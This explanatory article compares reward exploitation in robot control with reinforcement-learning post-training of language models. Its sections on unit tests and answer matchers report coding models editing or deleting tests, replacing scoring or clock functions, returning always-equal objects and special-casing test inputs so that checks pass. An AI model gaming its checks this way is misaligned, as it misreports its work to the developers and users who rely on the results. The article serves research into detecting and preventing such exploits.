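# Reward exploitation in robot control and in language model training

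## How robots and language models are trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system so that highly scored behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to train robots to grasp and assemble things. Developers of language models use it in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, to make the model better at following instructions, solving problems and using software tools. In both settings, a system sometimes earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

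In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained a robot controller to open a drawer, using a reward that a neural network computed from camera images. The controller's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on objects the instruction had not named, because the network scored those failed attempts above other failures. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that language models trained to write code have overwritten the unit tests meant to check their programs, so that the tests passed without a correct program.

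Both cases come out of the same loop. A policy is the trained system seen as a rule: observations or a prompt go in, actions or text come out. The environment is everything that responds to those actions and determines what the policy meets next. One complete attempt, such as one robot trial or one model answer, is a rollout. The reward scores the rollout, or single steps of it, and the update then changes the policy's parameters so that rollouts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. In symbols, with s_t for the situation at step t and a_t for the action taken, training looks for the policy that maximises

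E[ Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ],

which is the average total reward r over many rollouts, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. What the designers wanted enters this expression only through r.

### The loop on a robot

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms to seat memory cards in a motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. At each step, the policy receives images from cameras on the wrist and sometimes beside the table, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, along with readings such as the arm's position, forces and gripper state. For most tasks, it outputs a target velocity for the hand and an "open", "close" or "stay" command for the gripper. A conventional controller turns these outputs into motor commands and limits what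 the arm can do while the policy is still acting partly at random. Whether the card then slides in or tilts depends on physical dynamics that nobody has written down.

The reward comes from a classifier, a network that takes the images as input and returns 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. To build one, an operator steers the arm by hand for about five minutes and collects roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The resulting classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. Maximising the expected total reward means maximising the probability that the classifier returns 1, which matches the probability of real success only where the classifier is right. A failed rollout that is classified as a success, known as a false positive, earns the same reward as a real success. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples when they find such errors.

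To update the policy, the algorithm draws half of each batch from a store that begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and half from the robot's recent experience. It trains a second network to predict how much reward will follow from an action, and shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward. When the arm gets stuck, a person takes over with a 3D mouse, and the algorithm adds those corrections to the data. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to train and ended at 100% success, against an average of about 50% for policies that only imitated people. *ReF-HIL* (2026) follows the same pattern, with three cameras, 20 demonstrations per task and human corrections.

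Other teams change parts of this loop. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots share one policy, and operators label each attempt a success or a failure and reset the scene. Strictly speaking, this is imitation learning, but the operators' labels determine which of the robots' attempts the policy imitates. The training environment can change too. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, lists two alternatives to training on hardware. A physics simulator can supply detailed rewards but may not match the real robot. A world model, a learned network that predicts what happens after each action, introduces its own errors. Training on hardware avoids a mismatch with the real robot, but it takes time and sometimes damages equipment.

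### The loop for a language model

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe the same parts for language models. The situation at each step is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the environment only adds it to the text. In the basic version, the model receives one reward, for the finished answer.

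A language model has very little environment to exploit until it is given tools. A coding agent has access to files, a command line and often the tests that score it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* lists models that deleted assertions from tests, replaced scoring functions or ended a program early so that it counted as a pass.

When a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or running unit tests, that check supplies the reward. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody can write such a program for tact or good advice, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of rollouts, a reward model (a neural network trained to score rollouts) learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human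 Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated learning from human comparisons of clips from simulated robot tasks and Atari games before language model developers adopted the method. The paper treats each choice as noisy evidence, and models the odds that a person prefers clip A to clip B as e raised to the power of A's total predicted reward minus B's.

Language model training commonly adds a KL penalty, which grows as the trained policy's distribution of rollouts moves away from the starting policy's. The penalty is meant to keep the language fluent and discourage exploits. Clay and colleagues write the objective as the average of r/c minus this penalty, where r is the reward. A larger c gives the reward less weight and so keeps the model closer to the starting policy.

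The starting policy also matters because the update can only strengthen what the policy already produces. In a deliberately small experiment, Clay and colleagues rewarded models for writing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned it, while one that started near 0.5% never did. Giving partial credit for near misses can solve this problem. Similarly, an exploit has to appear in some rollout, at least in part, before training can make it common.

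### What counts as an exploit

Training optimises a proxy reward, a signal that stands in for the outcome the designers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the mismatch between the two the "proxy gap" and points out that nobody observes the true objective directly. From here on, "exploit" means behaviour that earns high proxy reward without achieving the intended outcome.

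In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for reward exploitation. Their examples include an agent that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it and a simulated hand that fooled its human evaluators. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so they also include a simulated walker that exploits a simulator bug to slide along. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate exploits of the reward from exploits of the environment, but the category depends on how the designers fix the problem. When StarCraft agents won by walking out of bounds and handing their units to the game's built-in AI, the designers changed the boundary logic, so the case was classified as an environment exploit. Dharna and colleagues write that it would have been classified as a reward exploit if the designers had added a penalty instead.

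Reward exploitation is more often called "reward hacking", a term with more than one meaning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, use it for misbehaviour that comes from flaws in the learning objective, which ties the term to training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies it to models that had no training on the task. These models collected high visible reward in small grid-world games but did poorly on a hidden safety objective.

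*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the term covers two phenomena, each of which can occur without the other. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task that someone has given it in words, however it was trained. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, can come from a flawed training reward without any task being gamed. Conversely, a model can learn to cheat from documents about reward hacking, without a flawed reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, knowingly uses the term in the broad sense. In a footnote quoted in the discussion under the post, it acknowledges that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, but takes the cheating as evidence of what they learned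 in training. The post's author replies that this is one of several plausible causes, which seems right, since the training reward cannot be inferred from a test score alone.

Turner, in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, identifies another ambiguity in the term "reward hacking", which has been used for both specification gaming and reward tampering, where a system interferes with the mechanism that issues the reward. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

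Comparing robots with language models requires a narrow sense of reward exploitation, in which there is a gap between the reward that training optimised and the outcome the designers wanted. Tampering counts when training rewards it. Cheating on a test outside training is task gaming, and whether the model learned to cheat by exploiting a reward in training is a separate question.

### When a proxy is hackable

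*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. A proxy reward is hackable if switching between two of the policies under consideration can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner prefers the second. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms, because switching to a set with a higher proxy score never makes the owner worse off.

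The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 for the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is always hackable unless it is constant or ranks policies the same way as the true reward. Both training loops above use randomised policies, so almost any imperfect reward in either setting is hackable in theory.

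This result firmly establishes what is possible, but it leaves open whether a given training run will ever find the bad change of policy. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative for this reason. It also compares averages, which can hide exploits. In the drawer experiment, training improved the policy as measured by task success, but the wrong-object rollouts were still exploits. The effect also appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

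### Where the two settings differ

If nearly every proxy reward can be hacked, the important questions are which exploits emerge during training and who notices them. Robot training and language model training differ in several ways that could affect both.

Robot control and language model training differ first in the source of the reward. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour and found that the easier a verdict is to obtain and the more often it is given, the less one can infer about the task from a high score. Mathematics and code can be checked easily against well-defined criteria, but a robot's success usually has to be inferred from imperfect sensors.

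The number of rollouts also differs. Unlike a robot, a language model needs no one to reset physical objects between attempts. *VLAW* (2026), which alternates between improving a robot policy and a world model, used 50 real rollouts for each category of task. Luo and colleagues used at most roughly 660 to 3,000 rollouts per task, estimated by dividing training time by the finished policy's time per attempt and ignoring resets.

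Robots and language models also leave different records of what they did. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,118 robot rollouts with three camera views, joint states and actions, but an operator still had to judge each rollout. A language model often leaves a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer or action. Baker and colleagues found that a second model could catch exploits far better when it read this reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

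| | Robot control | Language model post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the reward | A person, a sensor or simulator rule, or a network reading camera images | An automatic check for mathematics and code; a reward model fitted to human comparisons for much of the rest |
| What the environment is made of | Physical objects, a physics simulator or a learned world model | Text alone, or software such as files, tools and tests |
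| What the starting policy already knows | From a pretrained image network plus 20–30 demonstrations (Luo and colleagues) to a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into motions (*Learning from Fleet Experience*) | Language, code, and what tests and rewards are |
| How many rollouts a run uses | On hardware, from 50 per task category (*VLAW*) to at most a few thousand per task (Luo and colleagues); more in simulation | As many as computing time allows; even small experiments drew on 10,000 prompts (Clay and colleagues) |
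| What an observer can inspect | Video, joint readings and actions, usually with no stated reasons | The full text, the tool calls and often a chain of thought |

A robot trained in simulation has features from both columns. Software simulates its physics, resetting it takes almost no effort, and a program can read the exact position of every object. The flipped Lego brick and the hand that fooled its evaluators both come from simulators, so they are weaker evidence about physical robots than their fame suggests.

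## Hand-written rewards and automatic checks

A reward written as code depends on things that code can read, such as the position of an object, the state of a sensor or the output of a program. Code cannot directly check whether bricks are stacked properly or a program is correct, so engineers pick a measurement that normally accompanies the outcome they want.

### Lego bricks, a bicycle and a vacuum cleaner

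In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the arm learned nothing, because its initial random movements almost never stacked the bricks.

Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate stages. The arm received 0.125 when its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the finished stack. Two further terms grew smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the held brick neared its place on the stack. The researchers used the 3 cm term to detect a grasp, reasoning that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

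While the team was still designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. The code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues later reported that the reward was based on the height of the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick raised that face a full brick's height above the table, so the arm could get the reward without holding anything.

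The same design process produced a second, less famous failure. The arm picked up the brick and kept holding it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published values, holding the brick for all 150 steps of an attempt earns at most 37.5 from the grasping term, whereas policies that stacked reliably collected more than 100 in total. But to learn to stack, the arm had to get through a period in which its reward fell.

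Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage quoted in lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised for the rest. The bicycle was simulated, although the paper's abstract calls bicycle riding a "real-world problem". In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article about the balancing task, Randløv (1998) describes a computer simulation of a bicycle with a vertical front fork, which made the equations simpler.

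In an often told case from 2018, another simulated robot arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. A well-known example on real hardware is a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors. The owner reported online that it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back, but this was not a published experiment.

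Most of the best-known robot cases happened in simulation. Popov and colleagues point out that a real arm would need extra instruments to locate the bricks, and those instruments would have their own flaws. Still, the flipped brick and the circling bicycle did not depend on bugs in a physics engine, as some exploits do. A real robot would earn reward for the same flip if a tracking marker were on the wrong face of the brick.

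### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

Engineers call extra rewards for intermediate progress "shaping". It is hard to do without when success is rare, but as the bicycle shows, it can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their method assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be higher for situations closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to the next situation s' is

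F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor from the training objective. Moving to a better situation earns a bonus, and moving back costs it again.

A small example, with numbers adapted from Klassen's slides, shows the difference. A bicycle can move back and forth between two places, Far and Near. From Near it can also move to the goal, which ends the attempt and gives a reward of 100. Every other move gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The naive scheme adds 3 for each move from Far to Near. The potential-based scheme sets Φ(Far) = 0, Φ(Near) = 3 and Φ(goal) = 0.

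| Move | Original reward | With a naive bonus | With a potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to Near | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Near back to Far | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One full loop | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Near to goal | +100 | +100 | +97 |
| Far to Near to goal | +99 | +102 | +99 |
| One loop, then Far to Near to goal | +97 | +103 | +97 |

Under the naive scheme, each loop adds 1 to the total, so however large the reward at the goal, the agent can always increase its total by going round once more before collecting it. Under the potential-based scheme, each loop subtracts 2, as it did without the bonus. The bonuses still cancel with discounting. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is 2.7 on the way to Near and −3 on the way back, but the −3 arrives one step later, so it counts for only −2.7.

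The cancellation works for any route. Over an attempt that starts in s₀ and ends after T steps in s_T, the extra rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the potential at the end is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy that starts from s₀, so the policies' ranking stays the same. If attempts could finish in places with different potentials, a policy could earn extra reward by choosing where to finish.

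Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the engineer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward can make a worse policy rank best, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. They trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards of these other kinds. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example from the video game Coast Runners, in which a boat earned a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along a race track. The boat circled, hitting the same blocks, and did not finish the race.

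Robotics engineers have mostly done without this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a simulated humanoid learning to run, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards. The Lego reward is one of these, since the arm receives reward at every step while it holds the brick. In a potential-based version, lifting the brick would add reward once and putting it down would subtract the same amount, so continuing to hold it would add nothing. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping, by starting attempts at various points along a successful run so that the arm was sometimes already close to a finished stack. The plain reward of 1 for stacking was then enough for the arm to learn the task in a million steps. This method requires a person or an existing controller that can already do the task.

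The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so it does not help when that reward is wrong. Whether it would have helped with the flipped brick depends on which reward contained the mistake. Popov and colleagues place the mistake in the grasping term, an intermediate reward. If the final reward for stacking was right, a potential-based grasping term could not have made flipping the best policy. Krakovna and colleagues describe the height of the bottom face as the reward for the stacking task itself. In that case flipping is the best policy, and potential-based shaping cannot change that. The only remedy is to define success better. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick.

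### Unit tests and answer matchers

For language models, the hand-written reward is usually an RLVR check, either an answer matcher or a unit test. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with a stored value. Neither check rewards intermediate progress, so the shaping problem mostly disappears, but the measurement problem remains. A program can return the right values for the tested inputs and fail on all others, and a solution can reach the right number through invalid reasoning. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this because the flaw is in the final reward.

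The robot arm could find the wrong reference point only by happening to turn a brick over, but a coding agent with access to the test file can read the expected results directly.

METR's evaluations in 2025 brought such behaviour to wide attention. They used tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems, and HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, OpenAI's o3 and other models cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways. In one case, o3 replaced the function that reads the clock, so that the scoring program measured the wrong running time. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR counted exploits in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%) by the later GPT-5 across the two sets. GPT-5's rate was lower, at 0.7%, on the unambiguous tasks in *EvilGenie*'s own programming benchmark, possibly because the benchmark's tasks were simpler.

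Averages of this kind can hide large differences between tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a one-week student project, describes o3 exploiting a single RE-Bench task in all 10 attempts, as judged by another language model. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction with more information about the situation reduced the count to 3 of 10. Ten attempts are very few, but the result suggests that the design of a task can matter more than any overall tendency of the model.

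All these counts depend on someone recognising an exploit when it occurs. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided that problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects), and had a language model alter the unit tests to contradict the task descriptions. One task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The model being tested is instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so if its program passes, it must have broken at least one of those instructions.

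To confirm that the altered SWE-bench tests were impossible to pass, Zhong and colleagues ran them on the original, correct fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded any test that either passed. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed, and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value, it passed 2.9%. Stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in the comparison cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

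The models used four methods: editing the tests despite the instruction, returning a special object that counted as equal to anything, counting calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input, and recognising a test's input and returning the expected value. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four.

These percentages say how often a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass, so they are far higher than one should expect on ordinary tasks. Like METR's counts, they measure task gaming by finished models, not exploits of a training reward. What they do show clearly is how much depends on the setup:

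- **Wording.** On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all tests, which partly excuses it. But a prompt that asked only for a function matching the description still gave rates above 85% for GPT-5 and o3.
- **Access.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped the edits, but left the other three methods available.
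- **A way out.** When models could flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

A newer benchmark, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), plants known exploits in 21 text-based games so a program can detect when a model uses one. A model's exploit rate for one kind of flaw did not predict its rate for another, and rates varied even between flaws of the same kind. A single exploit rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were used to measure it.

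EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of planted exploit. The set is meant for studying how such behaviour arises in training. Each type of exploit has its own flawed check, and a separate secure check shows whether the program works. The gap between the two scores measures how much reward the model gets without solving the problem. This measure is imperfect because a flawed check can also pass an honest attempt that contains a bug.

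The EleutherAI researchers expected reinforcement learning to produce exploits but had trouble getting any. In their runs with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, exploitation grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked the model to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the checks grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward.

EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suggests that this large difference in unprompted use, despite similar ability, may explain the slow learning in the earlier runs.

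### Random errors and repeatable errors

Real checks make many errors, but training tolerates many of them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three of these researchers made unit tests return the wrong verdict at random. With up to 20% of verdicts wrong, the trained model's average score on validation problems stayed within about one point of its score with accurate tests.

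If a check gives a random wrong verdict 20% of the time, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one gets 0.2. Training therefore still moves towards correct answers, but more slowly. All incorrect answers get the same average reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from the check's errors.

Training can exploit a repeatable error even if it is rare, unlike random noise. Suppose a check is wrong about only 1 in 1,000 possible programs, but one of those programs quits before the tests run and is counted as a pass. It earns a reward of 1 every time, the same as a correct solution, and usually takes less effort. Once it has appeared in a few rollouts, training can make it common despite the check's low overall error rate. Similarly, random noise in the Lego arm's height measurement would have slowed its learning, but the wrong reference point rewarded a flip every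 time.

In their main experiments, which were closer to practice than tests with random noise, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen 3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with other language models judging each answer against a list of criteria. Two low-cost choices of judge came within 1 to 3 points of the best judge on average and cut the estimated cost of grading by about 99% compared with the strongest models used as references. How well a judge agreed with these reference models did not reliably predict how good the trained model was.

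One pair of results is less reassuring than the paper's title. On the hard medical questions, two judges agreed with the references about equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of about 0.76. The model trained with Gemma 4 26B as judge was among the best, but the model trained with Qwen 3 8B, which in this case was judging a copy of itself, ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues do not explain the failure. They also did not test specifically for biases that a policy could exploit, so their results provide little evidence about repeatable errors.

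Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied that difference in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to calculate everything. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The number of errors in the check therefore stayed the same, while Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

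Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the network then answered 97% of problems correctly. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share after training was 16% and accuracy was 84%, though results varied widely between runs. GRPO, a training algorithm widely used for language models, lowered the share by about 10 percentage points when the wrong answers were all different and raised it by about 66 points when they were the same.

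This happens because a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one problem also changes its answers to the others. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. In a simplified version of the analysis, a wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the correct ones when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network as a control, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

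This may help to settle a disagreement between earlier studies, some of which found that reinforcement learning only preserves exploits the starting model already had, while others found that it amplifies them. Theory supports the first view for a policy trained all the way to the optimum with a KL penalty. That policy gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π_start(y | x) · e^{r(x, y)/c},

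where π_start is the starting policy and c, as before, sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. A correct answer and an accepted wrong one have the same reward r, so training multiplies both by the same factor. If the starting policy produced six correct answers for every accepted wrong one, the trained policy does too. Real training often uses little or no penalty and stops well short of this optimum, which leaves room for the effects of shared parameters.

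Li and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they looked at different kinds of error. Incomplete test suites accept different wrong programs for different tasks, whereas editing the test file works on every task. The researchers have not tested this explanation on a full-sized language model. Their network produced identical wrong strings, while a language model that recognises test inputs writes different code each time but still repeats one strategy. Training can probably spread a strategy in the same way, but the multiplication experiment does not show this.

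In Li and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of repairing a check depended on which errors the repair removed. They compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors. One removed a wrong answer that all problems accepted, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single problems. Removing the shared wrong answer left the trained network 8 percentage points more accurate than the other repair did, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The reward during training was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in a run with coding agents, correcting faulty checks during training roughly doubled the share of new tasks the model genuinely solved, from 9.5% to between 19% and 20%.

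## Simulators, learned world models and software environments

Even with a correct reward formula, a policy can earn reward for the wrong thing if the training environment allows something that could not happen in reality. For example, designers who want a simulated creature to swim fast might reward it for its speed. If an arithmetic error in the simulator produces that speed, the creature earns the reward without being able to swim.

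### Free energy in physics engines

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of computer experiments that surprised the people who ran them. The experiments used evolutionary algorithms, which make altered copies of candidate designs, score them and breed from the best. Like reinforcement learning, these algorithms favour whatever scores highest, so they can exploit the same kinds of error.

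A physics engine moves its simulated world forward in small time steps. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate each step. The method treats speeds and forces as constant during a step, which is accurate enough for slow movements, but the errors add up when something moves quickly. Some of Sims's creatures exploited these errors by twitching small body parts to shoot through the water at impossible speeds.

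A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy can come from. Its total energy should stay constant. Under Euler's method with a time step of h, each step instead multiplies the energy by

1 + h²ω²,

where ω is the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that takes about six seconds to swing back and forth (ω = 1) gains 1% in energy every second. One that swings ten times as fast gains about 170%.

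Other exploits used errors in how simulators handle contact. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. Later, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that set its time step by the number of cells in the robot's body. Smaller bodies got longer steps, and evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected contact, and the simulator then pushed them back up. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To stop this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for the time step.

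In 1997, Feldt used evolutionary search to develop software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, scoring each program higher for lower forces on the plane and pilot. The search almost immediately found nearly perfect solutions. They created a force so large that its value no longer fitted in the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore gave a perfect score to braking that would have been disastrous in a real landing.

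These errors, like the wrong reference point on the Lego brick, raise the score every time, so a search can build on them. Fixing one error may only lead the search to another. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used an algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

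Errors in simulated contact matter a great deal for walking robots, which move by pushing against the ground. In *Learning-based legged locomotion*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain that some early simulators modelled contact with springs and dampers, which let feet sink unrealistically far into the floor. Stiffer springs reduce the sinking but need shorter time steps, which slow the simulation. More recent simulators treat contact as rigid to avoid this trade-off.

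Walking policies can also come to depend on things that real hardware lacks. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, that learned to walk in simulation within two to three hours. Policies trained this way usually do not work well on the real robot. One difference between simulation and hardware is timing. The standard model of reinforcement learning assumes that the policy sees the current situation and then acts. On a real robot, sensing, computing and moving overlap, so the latest observation may already be out of date, and many algorithms then do much worse.

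A policy can fail to transfer to hardware because of simulator errors that gave it no advantage in training, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the policy exploited the simulator. Engineers often vary the simulated physics at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. This helps with both problems because the policy has to work under many versions of the physics.

### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

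World models make a different kind of mistake from physics engines, whose collision code a programmer can inspect and correct. A world model has only learned from recordings what usually happens next, and none of its code requires a box to stay where it is until something touches it.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The policy learned entirely inside a world model that generated video of what the robot's camera would see. They first trained this model on 16.5 hours of unstructured recordings from the real robot. A small network attached to the model supplied the reward by classifying whether each frame looked like part of a demonstration of the task.

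The policy found at least two ways to get the reward without grasping anything. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into the hand. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with what the researchers call an "invisible force". The first may have worked because a hand in a lifting pose usually held a box in the recordings, so the model predicted one there.

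The researchers then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box did not behave this way, and recorded what happened. They added the recordings to the training data and fine-tuned the world model. Such data is especially useful because the policy reaches states where the model is wrong and the error earns reward, which random exploration might take a long time to find. The researchers ran seven rounds, collecting between 11 minutes and an hour of data in each and 4.4 hours in total. In the published examples, the patched model no longer shows the box teleporting or sliding towards the hand.

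On the real robot, the final policy grasped and lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials, so most of its success did not depend on the hallucinated physics. A policy that only imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, so the advantage over imitation could easily be chance. It is also unclear how much the patching contributed, because Amigo and colleagues illustrate its effect with sample videos and do not compare final policies with and without it. They also looked for weak spots in the world model by having a person with a headset steer the robot inside it.

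The same project produced a more familiar exploit on another task, in which a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. With one training algorithm, PPO, the robot learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away to collect small rewards, much like the circling bicycle. Recordings of the real robot would not have fixed this, because the movement was physically possible and the problem was the reward.

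### Training on imagined rollouts

Two other projects from 2026 set out to make training safe even when the world model keeps making mistakes. Both improve vision-language-action models.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why hallucinations get worse during training. The world model generates each new piece of video from its own earlier frames, so a small early error can grow into an imagined success. And as the policy changes, it tries actions that are rare in the world model's training data.

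They address the first problem partly by always giving the model the first real frame along with its most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. They also start some rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the model has less to predict before the decisive moment, such as when the gripper closes. To address the second problem, they pause training once to collect new rollouts with the improved policy and refit the world model to them.

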